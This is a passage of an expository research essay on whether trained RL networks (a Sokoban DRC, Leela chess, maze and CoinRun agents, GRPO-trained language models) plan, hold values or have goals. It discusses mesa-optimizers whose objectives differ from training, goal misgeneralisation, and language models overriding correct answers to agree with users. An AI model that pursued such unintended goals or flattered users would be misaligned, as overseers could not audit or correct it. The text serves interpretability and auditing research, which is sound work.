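In the first run, both routes reached the target, but the long one arrived with more activation, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then removed the short one. The researchers attribute the extra activation to the kernels for straight extension. In the second run, they left one more square of the long route blank, and the short route won. The routes had the same lengths in both runs, so the amount of the long route left to draw must have caused the reversal. If each square takes one push, the agent incurs about 0.6 more in penalties on the long route, yet that route still won in the first run.

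In normal play, the route that connects first is usually the shorter one, because activation moves one square per convolution and a short route has fewer squares to fill. This process can favor the shorter route without measuring the length of either, but a longer route can connect first if its activation gets a head start.

The network's preference for short routes therefore comes from how fast routes grow and from the rule that the winner removes its rival. No path channel stores this preference, so an engineer who wanted the agent to ignore route length could not look up a step cost and set it to zero. However, an observer who applied inverse reinforcement learning to the agent's ordinary games would probably infer a step cost, even though the network's route scores leave it out.

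Value iteration would handle the same test differently. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the start of the 13-step route is worth 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 and the start of the 7-step route is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If an experimenter set false starting values that favoured the long route, repeated sweeps would correct them to 0.28 and 0.53. In the Sokoban network, a head start can decide the outcome because the losing route disappears before anything compares the two lengths.

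Choosing whichever route reaches the goal first is still a form of search. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, extends all routes at the same rate and stops when one reaches the goal. On a grid where every step has the same cost, this guarantees the shortest route, and the algorithm only has to check whether a route has reached the goal. The missing step cost therefore doesn't rule out search, but it does count against the claim that the search relies on estimates of return.

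The fading of activation along very long routes looks more like a limit on the network's range than a sign that the network accounts for the step cost by assigning lower value to distant targets. The fading resembles discounting, but it stopped long routes from forming even when no shorter route existed.

The test used only one level, one network and a hidden state that the experimenters built by hand. The researchers did not report the same test on the four retrained networks. A further test could leave two squares missing from the long route and three from the short one. If completeness decides which route wins, the long route should win by a wider margin than before.

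### What a value would have to do

The researchers' wording has become more cautious over time. The June 2025 version of the paper had "value function" in its title, and the December 2025 version moved the comparison to a value function into its discussion. The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, as published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, describes stored moves, part of a transition model and a form of backtracking, but doesn't mention values. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues wrote of "sort of a value function". An early version of the paper already reported the missing step cost and the contest between the two routes, so these findings alone can't explain the change.

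To be called a "value", a quantity in the network should show how the agent's options compare, derive from the outcomes they lead to, determine which one the agent chooses, and track what the agent stands to gain.

The path channels compare options only locally, through competition between the directions one box could move from a square. They don't compare complete solutions to a level.

They also help determine the choice, since the researchers could usually change the agent's next action by editing the box-movement channels.

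Activation in the network depends only partly on outcomes. Many routes begin at targets, where placing a box earns reward, and routes that hit walls lose activation. But activation that spreads from a box does not yet depend on any outcome, and the bias between directions comes from the weights. Bush and colleagues' network abandoned a route that would have blocked a corridor, which suggests sensitivity to more remote consequences. That was a different network, though, and the kernels explain reactions to walls much better than this kind of foresight.

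The claim is weakest on gain, because the long route won even though it was worth less. The size of the reward is also hard to find in the channels. Putting any box on a target earns 1, and the last box earns another 10 for completing the level. Yet the encoder applies the same linear filter around every target, so a route initially gets about the same boost whether it is for the first box or the last. Later layers could add the difference, but the training task put little pressure on them to do so, because the four boxes earn the same total in any order.

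The activations also behave unlike values once one direction has won a contest. On square 2 of the corridor, the Q-learner still gives "left" a value of 0.73 after choosing "right". The Sokoban network suppresses the losing direction's activation even if its route was just as good, so after the contest the channels mostly record what the network will do. The paper describes them as representing the "propensity" to move in a direction, which suits a policy better than a value function. If the activations ever rate the options, they do so before one direction has won.

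One could defend the word "value" by supposing a simpler objective, in which the agent earns 1 when a box reaches its target, with no penalty for steps and no discounting. Every route that works is then worth 1 and every route that fails is worth 0, so the 13-square route ties with the 7-square one. The path channels fit this scheme fairly well, with the race settling ties. The early text of the paper similarly held that the network has a learned value function that differs from the training reward in "benign ways", because it ignores plan length.

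This defence is reasonable, but it leaves a much weaker claim, that the network roughly scores whether a route will work rather than estimating the return it was trained to maximise. Even this claim needs a harder test than walls provide, because a push along a clear route can still make a Sokoban level unsolvable. Researchers could use a solver to find the best possible return after each push in many positions, then check whether activations early in the contest rank the pushes in the same order. If clear routes that make the level unsolvable scored as high as clear routes that solve it, calling the scores "values" would overstate what the network computes.

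### The critic in the same network

So far the argument has treated the route scores as something that the policy developed by itself. But the researchers trained the DRC with an actor-critic method called IMPALA, and the critic shares its layers with the policy. In simplified form, each update to the shared weights θ adds two terms:

Δθ ∝ A ∇θ log π(a | s) + β (G − V(s)) ∇θ V(s)

Here A is the estimated advantage of the action taken, G is the estimated return that the critic should match, and β weights the critic's error. The left-hand term is the usual policy-gradient update. The right-hand term moves V towards G and changes the same layers in which the routes form. These layers were therefore trained directly for two billion steps to help predict return.

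Training the network with a critic seriously confounds any attempt to show that a policy can develop values it was never trained to estimate. A critic's estimates can improve with information about whether the agent will solve the level and how many steps that will take, and a complete plan contains much of this information. Training the critic could therefore have encouraged the network to form long routes early, even though the policy head needs only the next action.

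But the path channels don't look like a copy of the critic's output. The critic estimates one number for the whole situation, while the channels hold separate numbers for squares and directions. The critic's predicted return also includes the step penalties, which the route scores leave out. The early text suggests that the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would roughly give the number of moves left. If this is right, the value head uses information about length that the network doesn't use directly when choosing between routes.

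To isolate the critic's influence, researchers could train three groups of DRCs, each with several random starts. The first group would use the standard method. The second would have its critic in a separate network, so that the critic still supplied A but the formula's right-hand term never changed the policy's layers. The third would have no critic and would compare each attempt's return with the average return of other attempts at the same level.

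The researchers should compare the groups at equal success rates as well as after equal training, because networks without a critic may learn more slowly. They would look for path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all competition in each group, then repeat the thinking-time tests and the contest between long and short routes. If networks with a separate critic showed the same mechanisms and test results, then training the shared layers to predict return would not be necessary to produce them. If only the standard networks formed long routes, the critic would account for much of that ability.

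The group without a critic would still learn from values in Fox and Loewenstein's sense, because it would use sampled returns. But the experiment would show whether a policy can develop route scores without ever being trained to output an estimate of return.

A simpler test could use the existing network. The value head combines the 256 units it shares with the policy head into one number, and an experimenter could remove that combination from the units before they reach the policy head. If the agent's actions stayed the same, its final choice would not depend on the critic's estimate in that form. But the test would not show how the critic had influenced the route scores during training.

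### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". It introduces the term "mesa-optimizer" for an optimizer produced by training, whose objective may differ from the one used to train it. Something can bring about a result without being an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so.

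The claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer is older than the discovery of path channels. In 2024, *Pacing Outside the Box* presented the network as a clear-cut example of one, although the accompanying paper concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. The early text of the path-channel paper said that its findings answered the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative". "Agentic" distinguishes the network from transformers that, on one account, solve linear regression problems given in their input. The distinction is fair because a Sokoban agent takes many actions, and each push changes what it can do next.

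The later work makes a much better case that the network searches, although the network develops pieces of routes in parallel instead of rating complete solutions one by one. The 2019 definition does not require a particular search procedure, and in their slides Taufeeque and colleagues define search broadly as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion.

Their definition does not specify where the criterion is represented, which is the harder requirement to meet. The critic explicitly represents an estimate of return, but the policy does not use it to select actions. The route scores do affect the choice, but they combine the presence of a target with how a route was drawn and which direction has stronger weights.

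The best candidate for an explicit objective is the network's record of target locations. Eight of the network's channels mainly mark targets, and the encoder also activates routes directly from targets in the image. An experimenter could erase a target from all of these signals and write a false one onto an empty square. If the network then planned a route to the empty square and pushed a box there, this would be good evidence that the record sets the search's goal. The record would still be less than a function that scores plans, though a lenient reader could count a simple test of whether a box reaches a target as an objective, since breadth-first search needs nothing more.

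The definition can be stretched too far. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network from earlier work at FAR AI, the organisation behind the path-channel study. The network marks dead ends and works inwards. It marks a junction negative if every branch it has filled is negative, and positive if one of them is positive. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two endpoints, but adds that it can optimise for only a very limited range of goals. Its method is close to the dead-end rule described earlier, which hardly counts as planning. If this network counts as an optimizer, the Sokoban network certainly does too, but then we learn little from the label about whether a system has an objective of its own.

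The Sokoban network is a better example of a mesa-optimizer than the maze network. The label is defensible if an explicit record of targets is enough. On a stricter reading, the system must represent the function that ranks its plans, and this has not been shown. The slides' hedge about values doesn't settle the question, because a search can have an objective without estimating returns. But the slides also call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", which is a stronger claim than the evidence about its objective supports.

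The distinction matters for auditing. Taufeeque and colleagues want to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. The early text of the path-channel paper also expresses the hope that, if language-model agents search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct their goals. In the Sokoban network, an auditor who read only the stored activations would find the targets but miss the preference for short routes. Finding that preference would require studying how the routes grow, or setting up a contest between routes that the shorter one does not win.

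## Has internal planning been found in other trained networks?

The evidence for planning in the DRC comes from one kind of network playing one game that suits it unusually well. Researchers have also studied the internals of networks that have no memory, play other games or were trained in other ways. Some of these networks look ahead, but in others the best-supported finding is a record of where a target is, which is much less than a plan.

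### Sokoban with other networks

Bush and colleagues first tried two other DRC shapes, one with a single layer that ran for nine ticks per action and one with nine layers that ran once. After 100 million training steps, the single-layer network solved 84.9% of new levels and the nine-layer network solved 94.2%. Using probes, the researchers found the same two kinds of arrows in both as in the standard network, and adding the probes' vectors to the activations steered both agents. With five thinking steps, the nine-layer network solved another 5.3% of medium levels, but the single-layer network solved only another 0.8%.

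In the nine-layer network, probes could decode the planned box routes in layers 6, 7 and 8. Rewriting those routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network changes its box routes only in layer 6, and that later layers compute the agent's own moves. So a probe's accuracy in a layer doesn't reliably predict whether changing that layer will change the plan.

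A ResNet differs more from the DRC because it passes the board once through a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, and keeps nothing from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks for 250 million steps, using the same actor-critic method as for the DRC. Thinking steps can't help such a network, because it computes the same output from the same board every time. Researchers therefore have to look at its activations to determine whether it plans.

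Probes could read arrows from the ResNet too. Their accuracy peaked at about the tenth block for box routes and about the sixteenth for the agent's path. This suggests that the ResNet, like the DRC, computes the box routes before the agent's path. In one level, the plan in the early blocks sent two boxes to the same target, and the plan in later blocks sent one of them to a different target. However, Bush and colleagues show plans from only four levels, and the network had a successful plan by the tenth block in just two of them.

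Interventions in the ResNet's first block worked very well for both the agent's path and the box routes once the researchers made the vectors four times as strong. They think the network drafts its plan there and refines it in later blocks, but early changes may work better only because more blocks remain to act on them. Either way, the ResNet forms routes, revises some of them and acts on them, so it roughly meets the three conditions for planning, though the evidence is thinner than for the DRC. These experiments studied routes and did not test for values.

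### A game with prizes of different worth

Mini PacMan is also played on a grid, but here the agent walks through a 13 × 13 maze eating food while ghosts chase it. After it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and the agent can eat them for the next 20 turns. The agent earns a reward of 1 for food, 2 for a pill and 5 for a ghost. Bush and colleagues trained a standard-size DRC on this game for 250 million steps.

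Probes for Agent Approach Direction worked well in Sokoban but found little in Mini PacMan. That concept covers the rest of the episode, and the agent does not seem to plan that far ahead in this game. When Bush and colleagues limited the concept to the next 16 steps, probes could predict which squares the agent would visit. The predicted squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or an edible ghost. The researchers also saw the network change large parts of these paths and apparently evaluate several at once.

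The researchers stress that these results are preliminary. They come only from probes, without interventions, so the paths could be a by-product of the agent's decisions rather than a cause of them. Still, the game is better than Sokoban for studying values because the agent often has to choose between prizes, whereas in Sokoban it has to place every box. An agent that passes some food to reach a ghost might be comparing a reward of 5 with a reward of 1, or it might have learned to chase ghosts whenever they are edible. Researchers could offer it a near pill and a distant ghost, vary the distances, and check whether one quantity in the network tracks both reward and distance, and whether editing that quantity changes the agent's choice.

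### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network. The full engine uses Monte Carlo Tree Search, and its network guides the search with a policy head that proposes moves and a value head that predicts the result of the game. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy without the search, so it had to pick each move in a single pass through the network.

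Leela's policy learned to imitate the results of a planner, whereas the DRC learned to collect reward by trial and error. The Leela engine plays against itself, and its policy head learns to match the share of the search's visits that each move received, which is larger for promising moves. The version Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network. Studying Leela can therefore show that a network is able to compress look-ahead into one pass, but not that model-free training would produce look-ahead.

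The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table that sets how much information each square receives from every other.

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on puzzles with a single winning line, counting each player's turn as a move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6 (first move), Black's pawn has to capture it (second), and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 (third). To find puzzles that call for look-ahead, they kept only those that the full network solved and a weaker version of Leela could not, about 22,500 of 900,000.

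Their main method was **activation patching**. They ran the network on a puzzle but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that changed Leela's answer but had little effect on the weaker network, so that simple cues would not explain the result. Replacing the activations on the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

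One attention head, in layer 12, often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting the single number for that connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Stopping those heads from carrying information away from the third move's destination lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Leela apparently works out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

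This is strong causal evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But the puzzles are not typical of chess. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This would be expected if support for each first move depends on what follows it, and it resembles the competition between routes in the Sokoban network. Cruz also found effects from the fifth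 and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit of what probes could detect.

The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent replies by capturing on the square the player has just moved to, and when checkmate is near. Cruz concludes that we can't tell from the evidence whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The two are hard to separate because a pattern could itself be a short line of play that the network has learned to continue. But there is no obvious reason why a network that merely recognised whole positions would pass information from a later move's square to an earlier one's.

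### When the look-ahead is right and the move is wrong

Even a working look-ahead mechanism does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's policy head to the activations of each intermediate layer to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the final layer. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

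The look-ahead also worked in the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the same connection in layer 12 again lowered the odds of the correct move. But the last layers increasingly favour safe moves, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles need a sacrifice. To test whether this preference caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

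In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move Leela chose. This matters for the question of values because it shows that the network can rate one outcome as better and still choose the worse one. The training target does not explain these errors, since the search would have given the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average.

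However, the value head produces these ratings only when it receives the resulting positions as input. The policy head has to choose a move from the original position, without those ratings. The result therefore shows that Leela can evaluate a position it is given. Leela also has a look-ahead mechanism that affects its choice of move, but nobody has shown that the decodable value is part of that mechanism.

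### The right skills and the wrong target

In chess, the aim of the game is the same in training and afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers moved an agent's target after training. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

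They call this **goal misgeneralisation**, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what the designers intended. In an ordinary failure to generalise, the agent would get stuck or run into enemies. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. An agent that runs right will pick up some coins by accident, which makes the size of the failure easy to misjudge. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from the standard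 agent's skill at avoiding hazards rather than any attraction to the coin.

These experiments measure behaviour, so "goal" here describes where the agent reliably ends up. A rule such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same result as a represented goal of reaching the end. Researchers would have to examine the agent's network to find out whether it represents such a goal.

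### A target that researchers can move

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, with PPO, a policy-gradient method that normally includes a critic. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

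Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. A planner that compared routes would not need straight-line distance, since cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away. The network's choice between destinations therefore depends at least partly on how close the cheese is in a straight line.

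In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels were active at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activity with activity from other mazes. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not only, through the position they mark.

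The researchers then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, at a position where there was no cheese. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work everywhere, and was less effective far from the usual route to the top-right corner. The experiment is close to the one suggested earlier for the Sokoban network's record of target locations.

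To measure how well the edits worked, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a chosen square. Across all squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent that took the correct step with probability 0.647 each time would complete a direct ten-step walk about 1% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

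Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the edits redirected the agent by changing where the network registered cheese, not how much cheese mattered to it. A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the cheese were not there, but adding it did not make the agent any more likely to do so. If the difference measured the strength of a desire, adding it should also have had an effect.

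An agent could also follow a movable target without search. These mazes have no loops, so the dead-end rule described earlier would solve them. If a network applied that rule and treated a high activation as the exit, moving the activation would redirect the agent. This may look like the flexible pursuit of a goal.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a broader standard. Its concept of "internally-represented goals" includes both learned reward models and implicit representations that play a similar role in policies without a model. The cheese channels do part of what a reward model does, since they help determine which place the agent steers towards, but they do not rank the places it could reach. Something in the network must determine whether the agent heads for the cheese or the corner, but Mini and colleagues did not isolate a quantity that represents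 the value of each. "Represented target" describes the finding accurately. Whether the target is also a goal depends on whether a goal must be more than a place that an agent represents and tends to approach.

### Foraging, and predicting what an agent will do

In Sokoban and the maze, the network receives the whole board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that have to remember what is out of view. Their game, ForageWorld, has a 96 × 96 grid, and the agent receives only a 9 × 11 window of it. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators. At each step it earns 0.5 if health, food, drink and energy are all above the halfway mark, and 0.2 less for each one below it. The agents were recurrent networks with policy and value heads, trained with PPO.

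The agents were tested in new arenas with their weights fixed. They first walked in widening loops around their starting point, and later took direct routes back to places where they had found food. Networks without recurrence did much worse, as expected if these return trips rely on memory. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of which food patch to revisit, and found that the agents favoured patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those with more predators, while nearby water made no difference.

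This pattern fits an agent that weighs food against danger, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as goal-directed and planning-like. But training could also produce the pattern in an agent that doesn't estimate outcomes. Cows run out and take time to return, so a policy that had learned to prefer less-used patches would make many of the same choices. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change the agent's hunger or its memory of a predator at the moment of choice and look for the quantity that changes its decision.

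In several experiments, the researchers trained the network to report its position relative to its starting point, as well as to collect reward. Agents without this extra training did worse in large arenas, but not in small ones. The ability to keep track of position over long trips, which spatial planning requires, therefore came partly from the researchers' design.

To estimate how far ahead an agent plans, Simmons-Edler and colleagues use a linear decoder to predict, from the agent's recurrent state, its position a given number of steps later. They compare the decoder's errors with those of a baseline that predicts the average displacement. A decoder could beat this baseline by using the agent's current direction of travel, so beating it would not be enough to show that the agent plans. The corridor walker has no plan, yet its position two steps later is easy to predict from the square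 it is on.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger compare how predictable the actions of explicit planners (MuZero and Thinker), implicit planners (DRCs) and agents that do not plan are. They hypothesise that an explicit planner's plan is the most informative about its future actions, because people can usually read it, and that an implicit planner's activations are less informative than such a plan but more informative than a non-planner's activations. A person who can read an agent's plan may be able to stop the agent before it acts.

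Their categories also show why the training method alone can't tell us whether an agent plans. They cite actor-critic agents as typical non-planners, yet the DRCs they count as implicit planners were also trained with an actor-critic method. The difference lies in the network and what it learned to do. Even if the hypothesis is right, predictability can't define planning, because an agent that runs right in every level is among the easiest to predict even though it doesn't plan.

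### Language models trained without a critic

Every network so far learned alongside a value estimate or, in Leela's case, from a search that used one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, does without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores each one. Training then compares the score rᵢ of each answer with the scores of the whole group:

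Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training scales its update for every token in an answer by Aᵢ. Suppose a model writes four answers to a sum and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the right answer contains a false start that the model later corrects, training makes the false start more likely too, much as REINFORCE did with the corridor agent's wasteful step to the left.

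GRPO still uses a value estimate, because the group's mean score estimates the model's expected score on the question, which is V of the state before the model has written anything. In Fox and Loewenstein's terms this is a volatile value, because training uses it once and discards it. But GRPO does not estimate the value of a half-finished answer, and it trains no part of the network to output such an estimate. It therefore resembles the third group in the experiment proposed earlier for the DRC, whose networks would learn only by comparing attempts at the same level.

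If a model trained this way used an internal estimate of success, that estimate could not be attributed to a critic, but it could have come from pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, the model has learned to predict enormous amounts of human text, including marked exam answers, reviews of failed attempts, and proofs in which the writer notices a mistake and starts again. Predicting such text well can require estimating whether an attempt will work.

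The same problem affects the best-known behavioural example. Bush and colleagues compare the DRC's revised plans with the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which sometimes stops mid-reasoning and reconsiders. The DRC changes a route in its activations before it acts, whereas R1 writes out a step, which becomes part of its input, and then writes a correction. R1 may well be planning, but much of that planning takes place in the text. The self-correction may also be a habit from pretraining that reinforcement learning made more frequent.

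Sandmann and colleagues draw a parallel between reasoning models and Leela. On their account, a reasoning model searches through possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers feeds the successful chains back into the model. They also cite studies in which language models' intermediate layers contained a correct answer that later layers overrode. In one study this happened after the prompt included false examples, and in another it happened because the model tended to agree with the user. So a probe that detects a correct answer, or an estimate of success, would not show that the model acts on it.

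Comparing the same model before and after GRPO would help show whether its value estimate comes from pretraining or from GRPO. Researchers could stop the model partway through many answers, let it finish each one a hundred times, and record its success rate, which estimates the value of the partial answer under the model's current policy. They could then train a probe to predict that rate from the activations at the stopping point, comparing only answers to the same question so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising hard questions. If the probe did equally well on the model before GRPO, pretraining would be the likely source of the estimate.

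An intervention would still have to show that the model uses the estimate. If it does, lowering the estimate partway through a sound argument should make the model abandon its approach more often than a random change of the same size does, and raising the estimate should make the model persist with a poor approach. If GRPO strengthened these effects, reinforcement learning would have taught the model to rely on an estimate it was never trained to output, even if the estimate itself came from pretraining.

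## Can a policy have a goal if it computes no values?

On several accounts, a policy can have a goal even if it computes no values. The criterion may be how well the goal predicts a system's behaviour, how the system would adapt if the world worked differently, or how it came to act as it does. These accounts disagree about particular systems, so it helps to apply them all to the same cases. Suppose four programs play the same Sokoban levels and make identical moves.

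- The **lookup table** stores one move for every position that can occur in those levels. An engineer filled it in by recording the moves of a tree-search program.
- The **reactive network** has no memory and computes each move in a single pass. It learned rules of thumb from reward, by policy gradient, and forms no routes.
- The **DRC** also learned from reward, but it forms and revises routes in its activations.
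- The **tree-search program** tries out sequences of moves internally before each real move. Its engineers wrote in the rules of Sokoban and a score for solving a level, and it has learned nothing.

Only the tree-search program has an explicit measure of how good a result is. The lookup table and the reactive network have none, and it is debatable whether the DRC's route scores count as one.

### Goals as useful descriptions

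The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the **intentional stance** treats it as a rational agent and predicts what it would do given certain beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, an observer is justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, even if no part of the system represents that goal.

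*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict more about a falling stone than the claim that it wants to reach the ground, because they also predict the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The best case for the intentional stance is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

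Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. If the observer initially considers the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed actions, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

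Suppose an observer watches the corridor agent take ten steps over several walks, all to the right and all towards food. Under the agent description, it steps towards the food with some fixed probability, and under the device description, it steps right with some fixed probability. The observer treats all values of each probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The ten steps then have a probability of 1/11 under both descriptions, so the chance that the walker is an agent stays at 50%, however many more such steps the observer sees.

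If the food is sometimes at the left end, and the walker takes five steps left and five right, always towards the food, the agent description still gives these steps a probability of 1/11. A device that ignores the food gives them only 1/2,772, so compared with that device, an agent is 99.6% likely. But a device with one rule for food on the left and another for food on the right gives them 1/36, and compared with that device, an agent is only 77% likely. The result therefore depends on which devices the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition of agency is relative to the observer.

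### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal helps with prediction instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. They start with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. Many policies could achieve the same average utility, so for each achievable average they take the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. In the settings used here, such policies have the form that an entropy bonus produces, with β in place of 1/τ:

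π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The observer computes Q from U. The number β is 0 for random choice, large and positive for a system that nearly always takes the best action, and negative for one that favours bad actions. **Maximum entropy goal-directedness**, or MEG, is the improvement over random guessing that the best β achieves:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π Σₜ [ log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ]

Here π is the policy the system actually follows, and n is the number of actions available.

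For example, a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on either. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. The prediction is best when β = log 2, because π_β then also gives the step towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

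A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 with respect to the cheese but 0.69 with respect to ending up on the right. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, although MacDermott and colleagues note that such scores could be given a minus sign. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

The mouse itself does not have to compute Q. MEG requires only that values be recoverable, so it can apply to a policy that computes none.

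MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid with a cliff and measured how goal-directed the best policy was for each size. Its score with respect to the reward was 37.8 when the goal covered one square and 18.9 when it covered four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy consistently headed for the nearest part of the goal.

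An observer who can choose any utility function can make any behaviour look purposeful. If utility is defined over a policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible MEG score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. A related problem is that many rewards fit the same policy. MacDermott and colleagues address this by defining utility over variables that exclude the system's actions, such as positions on a grid. Another option is to penalise complicated goals. Either way, the score depends on the observer's choices, and it can be misleadingly low if the system pursues something the observer did not measure. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of evidence, and a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

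### The same moves from different machinery

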